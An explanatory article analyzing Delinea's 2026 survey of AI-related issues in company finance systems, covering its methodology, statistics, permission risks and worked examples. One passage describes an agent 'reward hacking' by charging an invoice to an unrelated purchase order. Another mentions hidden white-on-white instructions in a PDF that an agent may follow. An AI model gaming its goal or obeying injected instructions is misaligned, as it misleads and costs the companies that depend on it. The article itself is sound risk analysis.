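# Delinea's 2026 survey of AI incidents in critical business applications

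## What the survey asked about: AI inside company finance systems

On October 27, 2026, Delinea, which sells identity security software, published a survey of senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 879 respondents whose organizations use AI in critical business applications, 84% reported at least one AI-related issue in the past year. Delinea (2026) named that group in the headline of its press release. Trade press coverage on November 4, such as THE Journal's *Survey Finds 84% of Organizations Reported at Least One AI-Related Incident* (2026), presented the figure as a share of all organizations and changed "issue" to "incident".

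Delinea uses its own term, "AI-related issue," for problems ranging from an incorrect financial transaction to an AI action that nobody at the company could trace or explain. How either can happen depends on what this software does and how people and programs get permission to use it.

### Business applications and the AI in them

A critical business application is software that runs a company's core work and holds its records. The enterprise resource planning (ERP) system keeps the accounts and usually handles purchasing. The human capital management (HCM) system holds payroll and staff records, and the customer relationship management (CRM) system holds customer records. Familiar brands include SAP, Oracle, Workday, Salesforce and Microsoft Dynamics. A large company often runs several of these systems, and Delinea points out in its marketing that each has its own roles and permissions.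 The systems also tend to have different owners, with the finance chief responsible for the ERP and the head of personnel for the HCM.

Entries in these systems have direct consequences. When a clerk posts a supplier's invoice, the company's books show that it owes the money, and when someone releases a payment, the money leaves the company's bank account.

In its most limited role, AI writes text, such as a reminder to a customer who is late in paying or a commentary on the month's figures, without changing the records. It can also propose an entry, such as the account a bill belongs to, for a person to accept or correct. An AI agent takes actions in the software, such as creating a record, posting an invoice or, if the company allows it, making a payment. In a January 2026 blog post, *2026 Application Access Governance predictions*, Delinea described AI in business applications as moving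 from "feature" to "actor".

That move was far from complete when Delinea ran its survey. According to THE Journal, 35% of the surveyed organizations had deployed agents that can take actions within business applications. Many of the 84% that reported an issue must therefore have deployed no such agent.

Other surveys suggest that finance departments took up AI quickly and then slowed down. The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 183 finance chiefs and senior finance leaders in May and June 2025, and 59% said their finance function used AI, compared with 58% a year earlier and 37% in 2023. The invoice software company Basware commissioned a more recent survey of 231 finance and accounts payable technology decision-makers in four countries. *Finance leaders back AI spending in accounts payable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 67% said their teams already used AI for particular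 tasks in accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers, but only 39% said they were ready to scale it up.

Such surveys can count even limited use of AI. Journal of Accountancy's *How are finance teams really using AI and automation* cites Gartner research in which close to 60% of finance teams were using AI, including those still running pilots. Only 7% of finance chiefs in the same research saw a strong impact.

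In Delinea's sample, 88% use AI, well above any of these figures. The difference in scope could explain much of the gap, since Delinea counted AI in any critical business application, while Gartner asked only about the finance function. Delinea's respondents may also come from companies that are further along with AI than most.

### One invoice, from receipt to payment

Suppose a furniture supplier emails a company a PDF bill for $4,200 worth of desks. Traditionally, a clerk checks that the supplier is genuine and that the desks arrived, types the details into the accounting system and picks the account to charge. A manager approves the bill, someone pays it on the due date, and someone later compares the bank statement with the books.

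Microsoft sells an agent that does the first half of this work. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes it as an autonomous agent inside Dynamics 365 Business Central, an accounting and business management system. The agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the supplier to the company's records, suggests accounts and creates a draft for review.

The company must first decide who may write to the mailbox the agent reads. If suppliers do not have the address, employees see each invoice first and can catch a forged one, as Microsoft notes in its overview page, *Payables Agent*. If suppliers have the address, the agent handles any email with a PDF attached.

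Next the agent looks for the supplier in the company's vendor records. If the furniture maker is new, the agent tries to create a record from the invoice. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent*, the new record stays blocked until an authorized person unblocks it. The block is important because inventing a supplier with a real bank account is an old way to steal from an employer.

The next step is to choose an account for the invoice. *Automate the Gaps*, a blog post by the Microsoft reseller Stoneridge Software, gives the example of a vendor whose earlier invoices went to office supplies. The agent can recommend the same account for the next one, which is usually right. But a supplier now billing for $4,200 of desks may have last billed for desk lamps, and the desks may belong among the company's assets rather than its running costs. Nobody loses money through this kind of mistake, but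 the accounts may stay wrong for a long time because the supplier gets the correct sum and has no reason to complain.

A person can catch the mistake in the draft. In Microsoft's sequence, the human supervisor can review, confirm or change the suggested details, depending on the agent's settings and its confidence in the suggestions. The agent then turns the draft into a purchase invoice. Stoneridge stresses that drafts do not post automatically and that a person still validates them before they reach the books. That safeguard depends on the person's attention, and a clerk who has approved two hundred correct drafts may not read the next one very carefully.

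The steps Microsoft describes end before payment. A company could also let an agent handle the later steps by giving the agent's account the necessary rights. Errors would then be harder to fix, because the company would have to recover a wrong payment from whoever received it rather than spend a minute correcting a draft.

### Permissions, identities and the separation of duties

A permission is the right to do a particular thing in one application, such as viewing salaries, creating a vendor or approving a payment. Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "accounts payable clerk", and assign the roles to accounts. An agent involves two sets of permissions, one for what the agent may do and one for who may change it. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent setup*, the people who may change that agent are those its access list marks as able to configure it and those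 with a system permission to configure all agents. Someone who can relax the agent's review settings has some influence over what the company pays, even without permission to approve invoices.

A non-human identity is an account or credential used by software rather than a person. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, includes service accounts, automated scripts, machine credentials and the accounts AI agents use to reach internal resources. Delinea wrote in its January post, without giving a source, that non-human identities make up about 60% of all identities in a typical organization. They are harder to keep track of than employees. An employee has a manager and a last working day, when the personnel department tells someone to close the account. An agent has a manager and an end date only if someone assigns them. Otherwise it can become an orphaned agent, which keeps running after the employee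 who deployed it has left.

Access governance is the work of deciding, recording and reviewing who or what may do which things in which application. In routine cases, a manager approves a request for access, and some months later a reviewer checks whether the person still needs it. The usual standard is least privilege, which means that a person or agent has only the permissions the task requires. Delinea wrote in January that in many environments agents run with elevated access by default, even when the task doesn't require it. It gave no numbers for this, but broad permissions are tempting because an agent that has them is seldom blocked partway through a task.

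Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or agent may hold permissions that together allow an error or fraud to pass unchecked. A clerk who can both create a supplier and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay himself. If the company gives the two permissions to different people, the clerk needs an accomplice to commit the same theft, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

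The conflicts are hard to find when the two permissions are in different systems. For example, one account may be able to add employees in the personnel system and release wages in a separate payroll system. Each permission looks reasonable to the administrator who granted it, but together they let the account's user pay someone who does not exist. Delinea's main argument on its Fastpath Access Control product page is that no individual application shows the full risk, which appears only when someone analyzes access across applications.

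AI agents strain this rule because much of their usefulness comes from completing several steps without waiting for anyone, and the company had often divided those steps among several employees. This can go wrong even without dishonest intent inside the company. If one agent can register the supplier, code the invoice and release the money, a convincing forgery only has to deceive that agent once for the payment to go through.

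The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 US law, requires the management of public companies to assess and report on their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. A fault that an auditor records, such as a clerk with conflicting permissions, is called an audit finding, and the auditor expects the company to fix it.

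### Delinea and its Fastpath products

Delinea sells products that address this kind of problem. The private equity firm TPG Capital bought two security companies, Thycotic and Centrify, in 2021, merged them, and renamed the combined company Delinea in February 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *TPG changes access management firm ThycoticCentrify’s name to Delinea*, 2022). Its core business is privileged access management, which Tarre (2026), in *Delinea buys StrongDM to boost AI-era identity security*, describes as tools that control elevated permissions for people and systems. The typical user is an IT department that wants to know who can log in to its servers as an administrator.

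Delinea's finance side came from its acquisition of Fastpath, a Des Moines, Iowa, company that specialized in access rights and had been in the portfolio of the investment firm Pamlico Capital since 2020. Delinea announced the agreement on February 21, 2024 (Fenemore, 2024, *Delinea to Acquire Fastpath to Revolutionize Privileged Access and Identity Governance*). The purchase closed after a regulatory review, and Delinea announced its completion on April 2 (Fenemore, 2024, *Delinea Completes Acquisition of Fastpath, Modernizing Identity Security with Intelligent Authorization*). The parties did not disclose the price, according to *Delinea acquisition of Fastpath Solutions*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Delinea.

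Fastpath is now a product line for the applications where companies keep their accounts and staff records. Delinea's *Fastpath Application Access Governance* describes four main functions. One product searches for segregation-of-duties conflicts within and across applications, and another runs periodic reviews of who has access. A third looks for conflicts in each request for new access before anyone grants it. The last tracks changes to settings and sensitive data, recording the values before and after each change. The line has ready-made connections to more than 50 business systems.

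Delinea has also moved into controls for AI agents. On March 5, 2026, it completed its purchase of StrongDM, an access management company. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) presented the deal largely as a way to secure agents. On July 29, Delinea (2026) released runtime authorization for agents, which checks each action against policy when the agent attempts it, then allows it, blocks it or calls in a person. The announcement is mostly about databases, servers and cloud consoles, which engineers use more than accountants do.

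So Delinea sold products related to nearly every subject in its survey. The survey report shares its name, "Application Access Governance", with the Fastpath product line. In January, nine months before it published the results, Delinea had predicted that 2026 would bring more incidents from excessive agent permissions if elevated access became common practice. Delinea stood to gain from a high number, and it also decided what would count as an issue. That doesn't make the 84% wrong, and after years of selling to finance departments, Delinea probably knows better than most what to ask them.

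## How the 84% figure was produced

Delinea asked finance leaders what had gone wrong at their own companies in the past year and counted the answers. It did not examine any accounting records. The figure therefore depends a good deal on who answered and how Delinea turned their answers into one percentage.

### Who answered

The full sample was 1,000 people, according to THE Journal. Finance leaders and finance technology leaders see very different parts of a company's AI use. A finance chief signs off on the accounts but may never have opened the screen where an administrator sets an agent's permissions. The head of finance systems probably knows that screen well but may not hear about a misposted invoice unless someone complains.

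The 84% is a share of the 879 AI users alone, so the other 121 respondents played no part in it.

THE Journal and a nearly identical article by the same reporter, Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), describe the method in two sentences. They call the survey "independent", which probably means that an outside research company questioned the respondents. This usual arrangement has some value, because people may be more open with an outsider than with a company that wants to sell them something. But the sponsor normally writes or approves the questions, and it chooses which answers go in the headline.

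Those two sentences omit the research company's name, the survey dates, how respondents were found, the size of their employers and the number of respondents in each country. More seriously, they omit the wording of the question behind the 84% and any list of issues respondents could choose from. Both articles link to Delinea's full report, which is the first place to check for these details before relying on the figure.

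Delinea has disclosed this sort of information before. Its *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), published in March, names the research company Censuswide, which surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries. In a footnote to its summary of the British results, Delinea dated the data to January 2026 and put the British sample at 250 people. Delinea published another survey in September, and Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reported that all of that survey's respondents worked at organizations with at least 500 employees.

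Company size matters because a company that processes more transactions has more chances for something to go wrong. The survey dates matter because AI products were changing fast. A finance chief who answered in April would have looked back to the spring of 2025, while one who answered in September would have looked back only to the fall of 2025.

### From answers to a percentage

About 738 of the 879 respondents (84%) reported at least one issue, and about 141 reported none. Delinea rounded the percentage, so the exact number who reported an issue could be from 734 to 742.

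The 738 respondents who reported an issue make up about 74% of all 1,000 surveyed. Delinea's 84% counts only organizations with AI in their business applications, which is reasonable because a company without AI there can't have a problem with it. But the headline "84% of organizations" is misleading when repeated without that base.

More than half of the 738 organizations that reported an issue had no AI agents when they answered. If the 35% of organizations that had deployed agents is a share of all 1,000, then 350 had them, and even if all 350 reported an issue, that leaves 388 of the 738 without agents. If the 35% refers to the 879 AI users, at least 430 had no agents. A few of these companies may have tried an agent and withdrawn it before answering, but most of the 738 must have had their trouble with simpler AI, such as a tool that suggests an account for a clerk to accept.

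Each answer counts once, regardless of the company's size or how many problems it had. A retailer with one miscoded invoice adds as much to the 84% as a bank with a hundred wrong payments. The survey counted people rather than organizations, so two leaders from the same company could both be among the 879 unless the research company checked for this.

### Why the margin of error is of little help

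Pollsters usually attach a margin of error to a percentage. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the standard formula for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.84 and *n* = 879, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points, which gives a range from 81.6% to 86.4%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would include the true share.

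The formula assumes a random sample, in which every organization has a known chance of selection. To get one, a researcher would need a list of all the companies that use AI in their business applications, and would have to choose companies from it at random and persuade nearly all of those chosen to answer. No such list exists, and commercial research companies usually use online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small rewards, selecting those who give a suitable job title.

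If Delinea's survey worked this way, nobody can calculate how likely any given finance leader was to end up in it. The people who did may differ from those who did not. Suppose that 64% of AI-using companies had an issue, and that leaders who had one were three times as likely to complete a survey on the subject. Among those who answered, the share with an issue would then be

(0.64 × 3) / (0.64 × 3 + 0.36) = 0.84.

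The survey would show 84% even though the true share was 64%, and the 2.4-point margin of error would not cover that 20-point difference. Recruiting 100 times as many respondents in the same way would shrink the margin to about a quarter of a point but leave the 20-point error unchanged.

The threefold difference is only an illustrative assumption. The effect would be much smaller if the invitation didn't mention the topic, and research companies often leave it out to prevent this kind of self-selection. Bias can also run the other way. A company in the middle of a serious investigation may have told its staff not to discuss it, and the finance chiefs of very large companies probably have little time for panel surveys. So the 2.4 points are best read as the figure's minimum uncertainty.

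### What "at least one" does to a total

The phrase "at least one" suggests that Delinea showed respondents a list of problems and counted everyone who picked any of them. Some surveys use a single question instead. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, another identity security company, prints its question, which asked executives whether their organization had experienced any AI-related security issues or close calls in the last 12 months. A list gives respondents more chances to report a problem than a single yes-or-no question does.

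Counting every company that reports at least one issue can produce a high figure even when each kind of issue is uncommon. Suppose a survey lists eight kinds of issue, each reported by 20% of companies, and having one kind makes a company neither more nor less likely to have another. The chance that a company avoids all eight is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17. The other 83% of companies report at least one issue, which is very close to Delinea's 84%.

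The same calculation gives these totals for other imaginary lists:

| Kinds of issue on the list | Each reported by 10% | Each reported by 20% | Each reported by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 76% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% | 94% |
| 12 | 72% | 93% | 99% |

The total is much lower if the same companies have all the problems. If one fifth of companies report all eight kinds and the rest report none, each kind is still reported by 20% of companies, but the share reporting at least one kind is also 20%. Companies report an average of 1.6 kinds in both cases.

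Real companies probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because a company with careless controls tends to have several problems at once. One event can also count as several kinds of issue. If an orphaned agent with conflicting permissions posts a wrong entry that nobody can trace, the respondent could truthfully tick four boxes.

THE Journal reports only that "some" organizations or respondents had these four kinds of problem. Without a percentage for each kind, the 84% figure doesn't show how common each one was. On a list of eight, the most common issue could have affected 84% of companies or as few as 11%, and a finance chief would set quite different priorities for fixes in those two cases.

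Delinea's March report illustrates how moderate shares for separate answers can combine into a total that covers nearly everyone. Respondents named the environments where they expected gaps in identity discovery to persist, meaning places where the company would keep losing track of accounts. The shares for the five environments ranged from 21% to 51%. If the answers were independent of each other, 88% of respondents would have named at least one. Delinea reported that 90% had at least one visibility gap, which its press release gave as "nearly 90%". Delinea does not explain in the report whether it derived the 90% from those five answers.

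More transactions, like more items on a list, raise the chance of at least one problem. If an AI codes 100,000 invoices a year and gets one in 50,000 wrong, the chance of at least one wrong entry during the year is about 86%. Few finance departments would complain about that error rate, and human clerks surely do worse. Yet the company would most likely be counted in the 84% if anyone noticed the mistake and thought it worth reporting. A count of companies with at least one problem cannot distinguish this system from one that gets one in ten invoices wrong.

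### From "issue" to "incident"

Delinea's title stated the group its percentage was based on and used the word "issue". The November headlines in THE Journal and Campus Technology left out that group and changed "issue" to "incident".

Readers can work out half of this change, because both articles mention the 879 respondents further down. The original word is harder to recover, because the articles also call the 84% "incidents" in the text. Both list the figure among their key takeaways as evidence that "AI security risks are widespread", although an accounting error such as a desk booked to the wrong account has little to do with security.

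Security professionals normally use "incident" to mean an event that has harmed systems or data, or threatens to, and that requires a response. Some of the problems in the survey are conditions rather than events. An agent can have conflicting permissions for a year without misusing them, and an orphaned agent may do nothing worse than produce an unread report. Companies should correct both problems, and an auditor would want to know about them, but "issue" describes them better than "incident", which suggests that something has already happened.

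In its March report, Delinea wrote that many organizations had not yet had a security incident linked to AI-related identity weaknesses, and it worried that the risk would stay abstract for them. Seven months later, 84% of AI users in its survey reported an issue. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and companies adopted more AI in between. Still, the two statements are easiest to reconcile if "issue" covers much more than "security incident".

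Sponsors also sometimes overstate their own findings. Campus Technology reported that 87% of IT and security respondents in Delinea's September survey had "experienced or suspected" an incident in which AI accessed more sensitive data than its task required. In its press release headline, Delinea (2026) wrote that 87% of organizations "saw" an AI tool do this, although some respondents may only have suspected it. Delinea's October headline was careful by comparison, and most of the distortion came later.

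### How reliable the answers are

The classic criticism of security surveys is *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley. The title alludes to surveys in which men report more female partners on average than women report male ones, although the averages should match if there are equal numbers of men and women. The paper is mainly about estimates of losses from online crime. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 raises the average loss by $50. That one unchecked answer adds $10 billion to the estimated total for a population of 200 million.

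A few false answers could not have produced the 84% figure, because one false answer among 879 changes a percentage by only about a tenth of a point. They would be a serious problem, though, for any estimate of what the issues had cost.

Their more general complaint, that nobody verifies the answers, does apply. Mistakes about uncommon events also tend to raise the reported rate. If 5% of companies have had a problem, at most 5% can wrongly deny it, while the other 95% can wrongly claim it. These false claims add up across a list of problems. If no company had any of the problems, but each respondent had a 5% chance of ticking each of eight boxes by mistake, about 34% would report at least one. The real effect is probably smaller, because careless respondents tend to make several mistakes each and would still count only once.

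People may tick the wrong box because they remember something from 18 months ago as having happened within the year, or because they read "incorrect transaction" as including a draft that a clerk corrected before it reached the books. When a survey lists many ways for AI to go wrong and a single "none of these" at the end, they may also feel that a well-informed person ought to have noticed something. But such a list also reminds people of real events they would otherwise have forgotten, so a higher total is not necessarily less accurate.

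A sponsor can get a high number without falsifying anything, by including mild problems on the list or choosing the broadest total for the headline. Delinea's March headline said that 90% of organizations pressure their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI, but the report describes the pressure as strong in only about one in five. The 90% includes companies where the pressure was slight. The October headline has a similar form, which is a reason to look at the shares behind the total before drawing conclusions from it.

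Some leaders who reported no issue probably had one without knowing it, because companies have trouble following what AI does. In Delinea's March survey, 80% of organizations could not always understand why a non-human identity had taken a privileged action, and one in ten did not know how they granted access to such identities. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, covered a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes the same difficulty.

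Undetected incidents would make the 84% too low, and the figure would partly measure how closely companies monitor their systems. A company that logs every action and reviews the logs each week will find wrong entries that a less attentive competitor misses, so it will look worse in the survey. The figure also depends on whether respondents could answer "don't know" and how Delinea counted those who did. If Delinea counted them as having had no issue, the share among respondents who knew would be higher than 84%.

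A survey of security staff could easily miss wrong transactions made by AI, which finance leaders are better placed to notice. When AI charges $4,200 worth of desks to office supplies, it uses valid credentials to do something it has permission to do, so security software would not normally raise an alarm. An accountant is more likely to find the error, when spending on office supplies looks too high at the end of the quarter. This partly answers skeptics of surveys like this, many of them in security, who usually worry that executives have only a vague idea of what happens on their systems.

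Internal audits give some support to this. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of executives said their internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. These errors were fairly serious and had got past everyone who was supposed to check the work. The 84% in that title is unrelated to Delinea's.

The reply is weaker for problems with permissions. A finance chief may not know that an agent still runs under a former employee's account. The finance technology leaders in the sample are better placed to know, and Delinea could test how much this matters by comparing the two groups. If finance chiefs reported more wrong transactions and technology leaders reported more permission conflicts, that would suggest that respondents were describing what they had seen. If both groups reported much the same problems,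 many were more likely to be answering from a general impression of AI.

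## What went wrong in the reported incidents

THE Journal names four kinds of issue from Delinea's survey: incorrect financial transactions, AI actions the company could not trace or explain, segregation-of-duties conflicts involving AI, and orphaned agents. Neither THE Journal nor Campus Technology mentions other kinds or gives the share of respondents who reported any of these.

The four kinds of incident differ a good deal in the harm they cause. People also discover them in different ways, which affects how many of each a survey can record.

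### Incorrect financial transactions

A transaction can have the wrong amount, supplier, currency, account or date, or the company can record it twice. AI can cause these errors by suggesting a wrong entry that a person then accepts, even if it has no permission to make payments or post entries.

Suppose a printing company sends a customer invoice number 10482 for $6,300. After three weeks without payment, it sends a scanned copy as a reminder, and the customer's AI misreads the blurry number as 10462. Accounting software commonly blocks a second invoice with the same number from the same supplier, but it accepts this one because the numbers differ. The employee who reviews it sees a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount and approves it, so the customer pays $12,600 for $6,300 worth of printing. The customer discovers the mistake when the printing company returns the extra money or when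 someone compares the supplier's statement with the books. If the printing company doesn't mention the overpayment, that may take a year.

Clerks made this mistake long before companies used AI. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) covers an analysis of $240 billion in company payments over one year by Trustmi, which sells software that catches payment errors. Trustmi found an error in $1 of every $48. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of the affected value, and data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches made up 20% each. The rest was mostly payments that were going to the wrong business entity or had skipped a processing step.

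Trustmi's figures cover errors of every origin, not just AI errors, and the company has an interest in a high number. Other checks might also have caught part of the $5 billion before it left the bank. But Bacudo notes that such weaknesses persist in large organizations that already match invoices to purchase orders, require approvals and search for duplicates. When an AI misreads an invoice, its error therefore goes through checks that already miss some errors.

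Very large mistakes are often the easiest to catch. If an AI records a bill for 900,000 yen as $900,000, the payment will exceed somebody's approval limit, and that person will probably ask about it. If it records a bill for 10,000 Canadian dollars as 10,000 US dollars, the amount looks normal, and the company overpays by $2,800 at an exchange rate of 0.72.

Agents can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with misreading. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) reports that the risk grows when instructions are vague, when nobody has clearly defined which actions the agent may take, or when it has no safe way to stop at an obstacle. For example, an agent told to clear all unpaid invoices by Friday might reach one with no matching purchase order. A clerk would call the purchasing department, but an agent with no way to hand the problem to a person may attach the invoice to another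 order from the same supplier that still has money left on it. That clears the invoice but charges one department for another's purchase.

Taking a shortcut like this can be a case of what researchers call "reward hacking": the model meets its goal, but without doing the job people had in mind. The cybersecurity incidents behind Alexis's article, which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, arose in testing. They show that agents can behave this way, but not how often agents do so in an accounts department.

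Some wrong transactions, like the desks charged to office supplies, don't involve a wrong payment. If an AI dates a December repair bill in January, the company reports too much profit for one year and too little for the next. The internal audits Gaetano described suggest that such errors can go undetected for quite a while.

### Actions that nobody could trace or explain

A company may be able to trace an action (find out who or what took it and on whose instructions) but not explain why it was taken, or the reverse.

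Business applications usually log important changes, including the time, the account that made the change, and the values before and after. When several people or programs share an account, the account name doesn't identify which of them made a change. Suppose an AI agent connects to the accounting system through an account named AP_INTEGRATION, which a nightly import program and two administrators also use. If a supplier's bank details change at 2:14 one morning, the log shows that AP_INTEGRATION made the change, but it could have been the agent, the import program, or either administrator.

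If the agent works through an employee's own login, the log attributes the change to that employee, even though she was asleep at 2:14. The company may then question her about a change she knows nothing about. A mistake by an AI would look the same in the records as a theft by an employee.

An action is harder to trace when it passes through several systems. For example, an employee may type a request to a chat assistant, which passes the task to an agent, which changes a record in the accounting system. Each system has its own log, and unless the same reference number appears in all three, an investigator has to match the entries by time. If the accounting system records 400 changes an hour and the clocks may differ by up to a minute in either direction, about 13 changes could be the one the employee asked for.

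Records can also stop when data leaves the accounting system. Anthony (2026), in *NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap*, describes AI agents that work with data from NetSuite, a business management system, and leave no audit trail. If an agent exports a year of sales and turns them into a forecast, the accounting system may record the export, but it has no record of what the agent did with the numbers, so an auditor can't trace the forecast back to the sales.

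Even a perfect record of who did what may not explain why they did it. For example, a log might accurately show that a company's purchasing agent changed a supplier's payment terms from 60 days to 10, but nobody knows the reason. If the company buys $2 million a year from this supplier, paying 50 days earlier ties up about $274,000, which costs roughly $16,400 a year at 6% interest. A search for wrong payments would find nothing, because each payment is correct.

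A company can ask a clerk to explain a decision, and a developer can rerun an ordinary program's rule on the same data and get the same result. An AI model's output depends on its instructions, the documents it was given, the version of the model and often some randomness. If the company didn't save those details at the time, it may be unable to reproduce the decision. The AI will give a fluent explanation if asked, but it may have composed that explanation afterwards from the same log the investigator is reading.

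Two other surveys suggest that many companies would struggle to trace an incident to an AI agent. In a survey by the security company Illumio, only 49% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they could fully see and audit every action an AI agent takes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). In a February survey by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, only 26% of 300 enterprise leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*).

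Both questions are strict. A company that can audit 95 of every 100 agent actions can't audit "every" one, so it falls in the other 51% in Illumio's results. These surveys also measure what companies think they could do. Delinea's respondents reported a narrower problem, that their company had been unable to trace or explain an AI action, which normally means someone had tried.

The search often begins when an auditor picks a few dozen entries and asks who approved each one and why. It can also begin when a supplier disputes a change. If the action turns out to have been right, the company has lost only the time its staff spent searching.

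### Segregation-of-duties conflicts

Agents commonly acquire this kind of conflict by inheriting an employee's permissions. A finance manager who has held four jobs in 12 years may still have the permissions from all four. If she connects an agent through her own login, or an administrator copies her role for it, the agent gets all her permissions, including any she has forgotten about.

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. This fairly describes the manager's case, where the conflict existed before the agent did and an auditor could have recorded it years ago. But the title goes a little too far, because the agent and the manager react differently to an email. Stojan points out that the content an agent processes can contain hidden malicious instructions. The manager wouldn't see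 white text on a white background in a PDF, but an agent may treat it as part of its task.

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes an extreme form of the problem, in which a company gives one AI access to email, purchasing, the ERP system and payments. Financial controls built up over decades can then depend on a single identity.

Even two systems are enough. In this example, which uses invented figures, a manufacturer has an agent in its purchasing system, and the administrator there lets it create suppliers. In June, the treasury department also lets it approve payments of up to $50,000 in the payment system, because treasury staff are tired of approving small bills. The two systems' administrators work in different departments and don't tell each other what they have allowed the agent to do.

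In September, an email arrives with an invoice for $48,600 from a maintenance company that does not exist. The agent finds no record of the supplier, so it creates one, copying the name and bank account from the invoice, and then records the bill. On Thursday, it reviews the payments due and checks this one against the company's records. The name, bank account and amount all match, and the payment is below the limit, so the agent approves it and the bank sends the money.

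The check on Thursday compared the forged invoice with records that the agent had copied from that same invoice, so the two were bound to match. If a second person had been responsible for approving the payment, that person might have asked which machine the supplier had repaired, and nobody could have answered.

An honest bill can cause a large loss in the same way. If a real supplier sends an invoice for $486.00 and the decimal point is too faint to read, the agent may record $48,600, which is also below the limit, and the company overpays by $48,114. A real supplier may well return the money, but the forger won't. With the forged invoice, no genuine supplier is waiting for payment, so no one will call to complain. The company may discover the fraud only when the head of maintenance sees an unfamiliar $48,600 in the department's costs.

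How much a second approval helps depends on what the second person looks at. Suppose the manufacturer receives 40 forged invoices a year for $48,600 each, and the agent accepts one in 20, or two a year:

| Who approves the payment | Forged invoices paid per year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent | 2 | $97,200 |
| A person who sees only the agent's records and stops one forgery in 10 | 1.8 | $87,480 |
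| A person who contacts the supplier and the department that placed the order, and stops three in four | 0.5 | $24,300 |

A person who looks only at the agent's records has the same problem the agent had on Thursday. The company can then show an auditor that two parties approved every payment, although the second approval saves less than $10,000 a year. Almost all of the benefit comes from evidence that did not pass through the agent.

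Haste probably makes such conflicts more common. Two in three organizations in Delinea's March survey said they do not consistently enforce controls when security requirements conflict with business speed (SecurityBrief US, *Firms relax identity controls to speed risky AI rollouts*, 2026). An administrator who wants an agent running quickly has little reason to check what it can already do in another department's system.

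The manufacturer's conflict began in June, when treasury granted the second permission. If someone had compared the two systems in July, a finance leader there could truthfully have reported an AI-related issue to Delinea two months before the forged invoice arrived.

### Orphaned agents

An agent that uses an employee's login should stop working when she leaves and the IT department closes her account. Giving the agent its own credential, such as a long secret key that lets software log in without a person, makes its actions easier to trace but removes this accidental safeguard, so the agent keeps running after she leaves.

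Some companies lose that safeguard even when agents use an employee's login. If a weekly report stops arriving after someone leaves, the quickest fix is to reopen their account. The company then has an orphaned agent and an active login in a former employee's name.

Suppose an analyst builds an agent that estimates the rebates her company will owe its customers. At the end of each month, it posts 3% of that month's sales as an expected cost. The analyst leaves in April. In July, the company cuts the rebate to 2%, and nobody updates the agent because nobody remembers it exists. On monthly sales of $1.5 million, it now posts $45,000 instead of $30,000. By the end of December, it has overstated costs by $90,000. Finance staff notice when they compare the estimates with the rebates customers actually received, and then have to find out where the entries came from.

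In this example, the agent did exactly what the analyst set it up to do, and no one stole or misspent any money. Old scheduled programs have caused the same trouble for decades. Forgetting an agent may be a little worse, because it can respond to new circumstances in ways its builder never tried. If someone renames the sales report, an old program will probably fail with an error message, while an agent may look for another report that seems similar and use that.

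Idle agents can also be a risk. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and system access, which leaves companies exposed to unsecured triggers. A trigger is whatever starts the agent, such as an email to a certain address or a request to a web link. If the link requires no password, an outsider who finds it can start an agent that still has permission to read payroll records. An idle agent produces nothing that would make colleagues wonder who made it, so the company will most likely find it by listing all its active credentials and asking who owns each one.

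### How much of the 84% cost money

Neither article about the survey reports how much money the issues cost or how many of them cost anything. The type of issue only partly indicates whether it cost money. A permission conflict or an orphaned agent costs nothing by itself, and an incorrect transaction can also cost nothing if someone catches it early.

The misread $486 invoice costs almost nothing if a clerk corrects the draft. If the company finds the mistake after posting the invoice but before paying it, an accountant has to reverse the entry. After payment, the company has to recover $48,114 from the supplier, and if the supplier has gone bankrupt, most of the money may be gone. A respondent could report any of these cases as an incorrect transaction.

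The weaknesses are still worth counting. If a permission conflict has a 2% chance each year of causing a $48,600 loss, its expected cost is $972 a year. A company with 30 such conflicts should expect to lose an average of about $29,000 a year, even though it will lose nothing in most years. That is a good reason to fix the conflicts, but an expected loss is very different from an actual one, and the 84% may well combine companies that have only weaknesses with companies that have already lost money.

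The two groups would have been easier to separate if respondents had also been asked for the largest sum lost, how much of it was recovered, and whether the company found the problem before it had any effect.

### Three documented cases

Companies rarely publish their bookkeeping errors, and the best-documented cases of agents acting wrongly in live systems come from outside ordinary finance departments. The case closest to finance was an experiment with real money in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, did the physical work.

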